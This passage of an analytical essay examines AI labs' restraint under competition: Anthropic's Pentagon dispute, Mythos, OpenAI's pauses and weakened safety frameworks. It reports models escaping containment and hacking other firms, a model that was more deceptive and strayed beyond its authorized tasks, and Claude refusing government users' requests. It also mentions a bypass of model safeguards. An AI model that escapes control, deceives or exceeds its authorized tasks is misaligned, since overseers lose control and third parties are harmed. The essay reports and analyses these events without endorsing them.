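The military still had AI during those months because Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the phase-out. The refusal at most delayed the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow, and the public doesn't know whether the Pentagon has since used any model for either.

Michael says the change has "been great." He says soldiers prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok, xAI's model, much faster than both. He would be unlikely to say otherwise, but he also made a point unrelated to the quarrel, that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model in an industry where the leader can change every month. A customer that has learned this lesson will keep several suppliers, which will make the next one that refuses easier to replace.

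Other companies could not yet supply everything the government wanted from Anthropic. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and used it to help defend critical software. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the district court, NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Trump had written in February that the government didn't need Anthropic's technology. That was roughly true of a general-purpose assistant, which several companies could supply, but much less true of Mythos, which had no equivalent from another company at the time.

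### What the refusal cost

Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic little, since the full $200 million is about one day of the company's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a far greater threat because it could also drive away companies that sell to the military. Anthropic told the court that it might lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

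Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged him in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin ruled in its favor on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had no serious basis for calling it a saboteur. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI "black box." Hegseth's formal designation letter was dated March 3, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin struck down that designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

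The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, which left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported. On September 25 it upheld the designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. He noted that the limits Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also said overly constrained models could end up "shutting down unexpectedly" and cause operations to fail, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

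The judges disagreed about the government's motive as well as the law. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the government was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

Katsas's worry is reasonable, and Lin's finding that Anthropic has no off switch doesn't fully answer it. A model trained to refuse certain requests could refuse at a critical moment without anyone at Anthropic intervening. But the same is true of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI says it keeps full control of its filters and can update them while the Pentagon uses the system. If the danger was a supplier's safeguards interrupting a military operation, OpenAI's arrangement seems at least as risky as the one it replaced. The Pentagon can reply that it trusts OpenAI more. In that case the designation was a response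 to Anthropic's attitude, which is closer to Lin's view.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, criticized Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and dissented in September. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court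 has overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What Anthropic gained

The public responded quickly. On Saturday, February 28, Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US store. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that day as the day before. Both figures cover a single weekend, though, and Claude had been climbing the chart since a Super Bowl advertisement earlier that month.

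Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast after the break, but the refusal probably explains little of this growth, because most of the revenue comes from businesses, which buy Claude largely to write software. The figures can't show what the company would have earned without the designation, so its claim of billions in lost business may also be true.

There is less evidence on hiring. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the Pentagon agreement, which she said needed more deliberation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their own names. A company competing for a few hundred researchers may value their good opinion more than a $200 million agreement.

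Critics could therefore say that the refusal was good business. Michael went further in the memo justifying the designation, accusing Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. But when Amodei refused on Thursday, he was under threat of a sanction that no American company had faced before, and he could not have known how his customers would react. Commercial motives may have made the decision easier, but it was far from obvious that refusing would be profitable.

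### Project Maven, 2018

Google had decided to stop work on a project for the same customer eight years earlier. Project Maven was a Pentagon program to automatically identify people and objects in drone footage, and Google joined it in 2017 as a subcontractor. When employees learned of this, several thousand signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

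Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data company that works closely with the military, took over much of the work, and Anduril, Microsoft and Amazon also contributed. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven, and the Pentagon raised the maximum to about $1.3 billion the following year.

Google's withdrawal kept it out of such work for some years and set a standard that other companies' employees could cite. Google dropped the pledge in 2025. Palantir had built Claude into Maven, so the Pentagon had to replace a supplier there again in 2026. The program has now continued after the departure of two leading AI companies, and Michael said in September that this part of the move had finished "months ago."

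### Face recognition

In face recognition, the replacement took much longer. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built a tool for identifying people from photographs of their faces and had decided not to release it. Facebook had similar technology and also withheld it. For several years no one else offered a comparable service on a large scale, although anyone could have collected the photographs from the internet.

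Clearview AI, a small startup founded in 2017, copied billions of pictures from social networks and other websites without asking, and sold police a search engine that could identify a stranger from a photo. By January 2020, when Kashmir Hill revealed its methods in the New York Times, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used it. Clearview had little of Google's talent or money, so the main obstacle to such a product had been that the companies best able to build it didn't want to sell it.

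The better-known refusals came in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to US police departments. The police lost little, because specialist suppliers such as NEC and Idemia went on selling software that compares a suspect's photo with a department's own mugshots, much as Amazon's product did. The refusals also can't have caused Clearview's rise, which had already begun. Clearview's collection grew from about three billion images in 2020 to more than thirty billion by 2023.

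Still, Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law in 2022 by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. If a wealthier company such as Google had built the same product into every phone, it would have reached far more people, and might have been much harder to restrain once they were used to it.

### When a refusal makes a difference

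Another company stepped in each time, but the delays varied widely. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon signed another lab within hours and had a full replacement in about eight months. With Maven, it had nine months before Google's contract ended to find other suppliers. Clearview took up face search roughly six years after Google held back from it. The delay seems to have depended less on how hard the technology was than on how many capable companies shared the objection. Facebook also held back from face search, whereas xAI had signed with the Pentagon before Anthropic's final refusal.

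Refusing can reduce harm even if a rival is certain to step in. In the simple sum H(own) − p × H(rival), the rival's harm is fixed, but a public refusal can change the terms on which the rival steps in. If the Pentagon's original terms would have done 100 units of harm whoever signed them, and the dispute over Anthropic's refusal led to a revision that cut the harm under OpenAI to 90, then Anthropic would have added 10 units by signing, even though p is 1. Refusing would instead have added 10 units if the customer had ended up relying mainly on a less careful supplier whose models did 110 units of harm.

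A refusal also affects whether other companies refuse later. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the designation stands, a smaller lab with the same scruples but without $17 billion in quarterly revenue may decide it can't risk refusing. The Pentagon would then have one more willing supplier the next time a company says no.

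## What happens when a company holds back a model or pauses training?

A lab that holds back a finished model or stops training the next one risks losing its position to rivals that keep working in the meantime, whereas turning down a customer loses it one contract. The size of that risk depends mostly on how far behind the rivals are.

### How far apart are the labs?

Researchers estimate how far one lab is behind another by giving their models the same tests and finding how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6. Google had passed that score with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, so Moonshot was at least five months behind. Epoch AI makes this kind of comparison for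 every day in a period and averages the results.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI points out that the gap between the US and China is therefore close to the gap between closed and open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give separate estimates for hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

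| Who is behind | Ability and period | Gap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, behind American ones | General, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, behind closed ones | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, behind the frontier | General, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models, behind closed ones | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
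| Open-weight models, behind closed ones | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure is a low estimate of how far open models lag. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the remaining difference in scores could plausibly be due to chance. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare their models for.

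Other widely reported comparisons can understate the gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford's AI Index put the best models from each country 2.7 percent apart, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, but a few percentage points can represent many months of work. In July Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Users may like chatting with a model that is much weaker at difficult tasks, and K3 did significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

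The leading American labs are much closer to one another. On Epoch AI's index, Google took the top score among released models from OpenAI on February 19, 2026, and OpenAI regained it two weeks later. By late April, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another, and the error margins were wide enough that the order could be wrong. If a leader can take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, none of these companies can take many.

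Chinese developers are further back partly because they have less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A short pause by an American lab wouldn't give Chinese developers more chips.

All these estimates depend on models that outsiders can test. When a lab keeps its best model to itself, as Anthropic did in April 2026, its true lead is larger than the published one.

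### Claude Mythos

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The same ability to find flaws could be used to repair software or to break into it.

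According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a tool as good.

Anthropic expected another company to need six to eighteen months to release a model with hacking ability similar to that of Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, a difference too small to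 show that either model is better with so few runs. No earlier model had completed it.

Anthropic was replaceable as the builder of such a model, since OpenAI matched Mythos with GPT-5.5 in about two weeks. Anthropic couldn't have prevented this, because OpenAI must have been well on the way to GPT-5.5 before April 7. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, didn't sell the full hacking ability to anyone who wanted it. It put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave less restricted models only to defenders it had vetted. Anthropic could still choose whether to release its own model to the public without restrictions in April, and neither it nor any other leading lab did so.

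For defenders, the important date was when attackers could get such a model without safeguards. In July, the best open-weight model AISI had tested was about level with Anthropic's models from the previous November and February, so it fell short of the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In late October, Epoch AI reported that a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The defenders' head start was running out after about half a year, though this result doesn't make GLM-5.3 equal to Mythos.

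By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company also said that checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. It then added about 150 more organizations to the project, in more than 15 countries.

Governments took notice sooner than they usually do. Anthropic briefed senior American officials before the announcement, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. By the end of April the White House was urging the company not to widen access, the Wall Street Journal reported. The administration had mostly resisted regulating AI, but it was now asking for more restraint than Anthropic had planned.

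There is little sign that Anthropic lost ground by holding back Mythos. It released another model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos, and its revenue more than doubled in the quarter in which it held Mythos back, though it might have grown faster still with Mythos on general sale. Some critics regard the decision as advertising before a stock-market listing. They complain that Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for the public but safe for the companies that were its best potential customers. After their free credits ran out, those companies were to pay $125 for every million tokens, or word fragments, that the model wrote. The critics' suspicion is fair, but if holding back a model is good for business, AI leaders can't also claim that doing so would hurt their companies too much.

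In 2022, a rumor about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot helped push OpenAI to launch ChatGPT sooner. This time, Anthropic announced that it was holding back and explained why.

### Fable 5, withdrawn by order

In June, after the public had waited about two months, Anthropic released Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, a version for general use. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the two are the same model, except that Fable 5 won't answer prompts about security, biology or chemistry.

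At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers the same day. Reports that the government had Fable 5 withdrawn are therefore right in effect, although the order applied only to foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

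The order gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures. It said the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, but the government published no evidence against its account when it issued the order.

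Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go back to "certain trusted partners," Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30, 18 days after the order, he confirmed that the controls on Fable 5 had been relaxed, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what the company had changed.

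This limit came from neither competition nor Amodei, and any other chief executive would have had to obey it. It also harmed Anthropic less than a voluntary withdrawal might have, because OpenAI was offering its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the time and couldn't take on all of Fable 5's users.

When a government holds back several labs at once, none of them has to worry about falling behind the others. But Washington can't hold back every lab. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. The White House later set up a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

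### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and resumed them one kind at a time. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, when OpenAI described these events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

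Besides the break-in, another of OpenAI's reasons was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release because of this concern, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7.

The pause was partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued (Fortune, 2026), and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources from frontier training to safety. OpenAI still spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research." Its new monitoring system is a permanent expense, using about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

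The pause did OpenAI little visible harm. The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after announcing the pause, and Axios reported talk of a "generational leap." Astra impressed users while Anthropic's growth slowed. It might have come out some weeks earlier without the pause, but customers evidently hadn't left for good.

On September 20 OpenAI paused again after another model got out of a restricted training environment, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. This time it halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It later described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its rivals carried on. Google had been training Gemini 4 since the summer, and by October 6 Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 to approved security teams.

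On September 28, in the middle of the second pause, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

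OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is better evidence of a leader's discretion than either pause. Almost any company would stop work for a while after its own systems had broken into somebody else's, if only for legal reasons. But OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 and could have sold it. The wait was short, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, then ranked OpenAI's best model second. Nobody knows whether GPT-6.1 would have put the company first in October, and releasing a deceptive model could also have lost it customers.

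OpenAI has also put off going public until 2027. A company with losses as large as OpenAI's has ordinary reasons to wait, so the delay shouldn't be counted as restraint. It puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, because OpenAI still has to raise money privately while Anthropic and SpaceX already have the proceeds of their listings. But it also gives Altman a few more months without public shareholders who might object to the next pause.

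### Could a company stop for a year?

OpenAI paused twice, for about two weeks each time. Anthropic kept Mythos-level ability from the public for about two months and delayed its next pre-training run by six weeks. These cases show that a frontier lab can slow down, but they provide little evidence about a year-long pause, which no leading lab has tried since the race began.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, so the company gained just under one point a month. As a rough estimate, a lab that stopped improving completely would fall behind by that much each month if everyone else continued at the same rate.

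| Length of the stop | Points lost | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.5 | Far smaller than the error margin on one model's score |
| 3 months | 3 | Best OpenAI and Meta models in April 2026: 4 points apart |
| 12 months | 12 | Best closed and open-weight models in early 2026: 8 points apart |

If the leading AI company paused for two weeks, nobody could detect the difference. After three months, it might be third or fourth among American labs but would still be ahead of the Chinese ones. After a year, it would be selling a worse model than one anyone can download for free.

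The true loss could be smaller, because a company that stops training large models can still do research, and repeating what others have done is easier than doing it first. It could also be larger. OpenAI wrote in August that the capabilities of frontier models "are rapidly accelerating," and if so, a company that loses a month now falls further behind than it would have in the spring.

The calculation also assumes that no other lab slows down, which is the most disputed point. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It argued that it could not sensibly stop alone because less careful developers would overtake it. In July, some people who share its fears replied that it should stop anyway. They said it could announce a pause of, say, three months, put its staff to work on safety, let outsiders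 verify that it had stopped, and ask the other labs to join.

Their best evidence is the response to Mythos. Researchers had warned for years that AI could be used for hacking, but the risk got far more attention from governments once a company gave up sales because of it. Germany's top cybersecurity official, for example, called for a national AI safety institute. A company that stopped training would be giving up much more, so its warning should be harder to dismiss. Its rivals would also have to explain to their own employees why they were carrying on.

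The same people argue that it would not matter if a worse company then took the lead. If AI turns out to be easy to control, they say, any leading company will manage it, because no company wants to lose control of its own product. If it is very hard, every company will fail. This argument leaves out the case in between, where success depends on how careful the leading company is. Anthropic's founders have always believed that this is the situation we face.

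Skeptics reply that a company can do this only once. If it stops, persuades no one and starts again three months later, its next warning will count for less. They would judge a pause by its effect on the chances of a worldwide one, which they suspect it would reduce. A frontier lab has customers, talented staff and the attention of governments, and it would be giving all of these up for a single gesture. Other skeptics doubt the comparison with Mythos. Anthropic could point to flaws in particular programs, which the owners could check for themselves, and it knew roughly what would end the restriction. A company's claim that it is no longer confident it can control its next model is much harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's directors wouldn't show their evidence when they fired Sam Altman in 2023, and within days he was back and most of them had lost their seats.

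Money is probably not the main obstacle to a three-month pause, since Anthropic has large reserves and would keep selling its existing models. It is harder to judge whether a pause would influence other labs. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer is the closest thing to a test, and it had a specific cause that everyone could understand. The mood had certainly changed by September, when the heads of several labs backed a coordinated slowdown, but they asked for one that would cover everyone. The closest any rival came to following OpenAI's example was Anthropic's six-week delay, which may have been unrelated. Two weeks may also have been too short for other labs to feel pressure to respond.

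If a long pause can be used only once, a leader should save it for when the evidence is specific, outsiders can confirm it, and researchers at other labs are seeing the same thing. The supporters reply that if nobody can control the system, evidence that clear might arrive too late to help.

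## Do safety commitments survive competition, and do rivals copy them?

A company can avoid arguing about when to pause by publishing a rule in advance. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published similar rules, and by the summer of 2026 all four companies had weakened theirs. The texts are public and dated, so anyone can check how much one lab's example influenced the others and how long the promises lasted.

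### The race to the top

Amodei expects good practice to spread largely through hiring. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to plan it. He grants that competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks this race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it.

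Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a leading researcher is worth $20 million a year to a lab. A rival would then gain by copying a safety practice that costs $40 million a year if it won or kept more than two such researchers. A pause in training that cost $5 billion would have to win or keep more than 250. Competition for researchers can therefore spread practices that are fairly cheap, or that customers also like, but it is unlikely to make any lab stop training.

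The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's recollection, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there, which would give other companies a false impression of what matters to recruits. His larger objection is that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low to justify the extra speed its lead gives the whole field. Amodei says a company in second place can still influence its rivals, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for being in front.

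### Who copied whom?

The best test is the spread of safety frameworks, which are published rules that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter protections against misuse and theft. If it couldn't put the next level in place in time, it had to pause.

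| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 21, 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks |
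| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI a draft, around the time of the Paris summit |

Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for the race to the top because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Amodei's theory would predict that these two companies would follow, since they competed most directly with Anthropic for researchers.

But the labs had a common source. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed responsible scaling policies, and OpenAI credits METR's proposal in its account of its approach. Governments were also pressing for such documents. Britain asked the labs to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI announced that it was working on one less than a week before the summit opened. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul agreement. Meta and xAI produced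 theirs only when the Seoul deadline arrived, 17 months after Anthropic's.

Imitation and government pressure probably worked together. Ministers could ask for frameworks more easily because one already existed, and OpenAI and Google might have written theirs later without a summit to prepare for. The deadline is a much better explanation for Meta's and xAI's frameworks than the opinions of Anthropic's recruits. The French company Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but, despite the deadline, still had no framework of its own in June 2026.

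Since then, much of the pressure on companies to adopt safety commitments has come from legislators. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published an additional document explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code. If Anthropic's example helped shape those laws, this may be its largest effect on its rivals, because they can't ignore a statute the way they can ignore what a job candidate tells them. This process relies less on the market than the one Amodei describes.

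The labs mostly copied the form of safety frameworks, which generally leave the final decision with the people whose discretion they were supposed to limit. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by a board committee. Meta's chief AI officer approves releases. Google refers to "the appropriate governance function" but doesn't make clear who can stop a release, and xAI doesn't name a decision-maker. Anthropic's chief executive makes the final decision, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. These details come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine companies by a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI.

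### Google and OpenAI make exceptions

Google's pledge after the Maven protests covered weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people." In February 2025, Google replaced this pledge and the one on surveillance with a general promise to weigh benefits against risks. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by saying that there was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it.

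This is the rival-country claim, but no foreign rival had made Google's pledge impossible to keep. Google had kept it for more than six years and remained one of the richest companies in the world. Other labs were moving into defense work at the time. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Google's pledge seems to have lasted until military work became attractive and competitors were taking it on.

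OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, conclude that it didn't raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk," and reported that experts were split, with several praising the company for publishing its rules at all. The contrast is a little misleading, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards.

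The reasoning behind the clause is sound for a single decision, because a second dangerous system adds less harm when one is already available. Repeated use is more worrying. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 100 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards of 80. OpenAI drops to 85. The rival, now under less pressure to look respectable, drops to 60, and OpenAI follows it to 65. OpenAI has stayed more careful than its rival but has lost about a third of its safeguards. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

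The framework did affect at least one release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, gave Astra the company's first Critical rating for hacking and said the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI didn't need the competitor clause, since it could say it was adding protection, and it released Astra two days later. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was already revising the framework. Experience with a first Critical model is a good reason to improve a framework, but outsiders can't tell in advance whether a company will tighten its rules or loosen them.

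### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's retreat drew the most attention because its promise had been the strongest. The 2023 policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its safety procedures. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this requirement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do, so the many reports that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own are nearly right.

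| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To delay until it matches or exceeds them |
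| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The bottom row isn't in Anthropic's list, but it follows from the other rows and describes the most likely situation. Anthropic also sets a high bar for "highly capable". Its working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

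Anthropic's promise for when it has a clear lead ties its caution to the size of that lead, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues does. Its promise to match careful competitors is a conditional commitment, which applies only if rivals hold back too. This would suit an assurance game, but Anthropic requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, so a single reckless lab releases it from the promise. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

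Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones could no longer do the safety research they exist to do. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in comments to Business Insider.

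In a separate post, Anthropic gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It had expected the capability thresholds to be clear, so that crossing one would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models arrived before the studies ended. Some of the protections that the higher levels seemed to require were also more than any single company could provide. For example, the research organization RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible." Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

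In exchange, Anthropic offered more disclosure. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments," and grades itself against them. About once a year, it plans to have an outside reviewer check whether it followed its own procedures.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says some of them now regard every lab's safety promises as worthless, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. One expert who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

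Anthropic's reasoning is plausible but not new. Its founders knew in 2023 that rivals might not follow, and a promise to pause was valuable because it would hold even when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic also says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals go ahead. It therefore withdrew the promise before having to keep it. That is more honest than leaving the promise in place and ignoring it later. But if a company withdraws each promise once it sees that keeping it would hurt it, rivals can't use its promises to predict what it will do.

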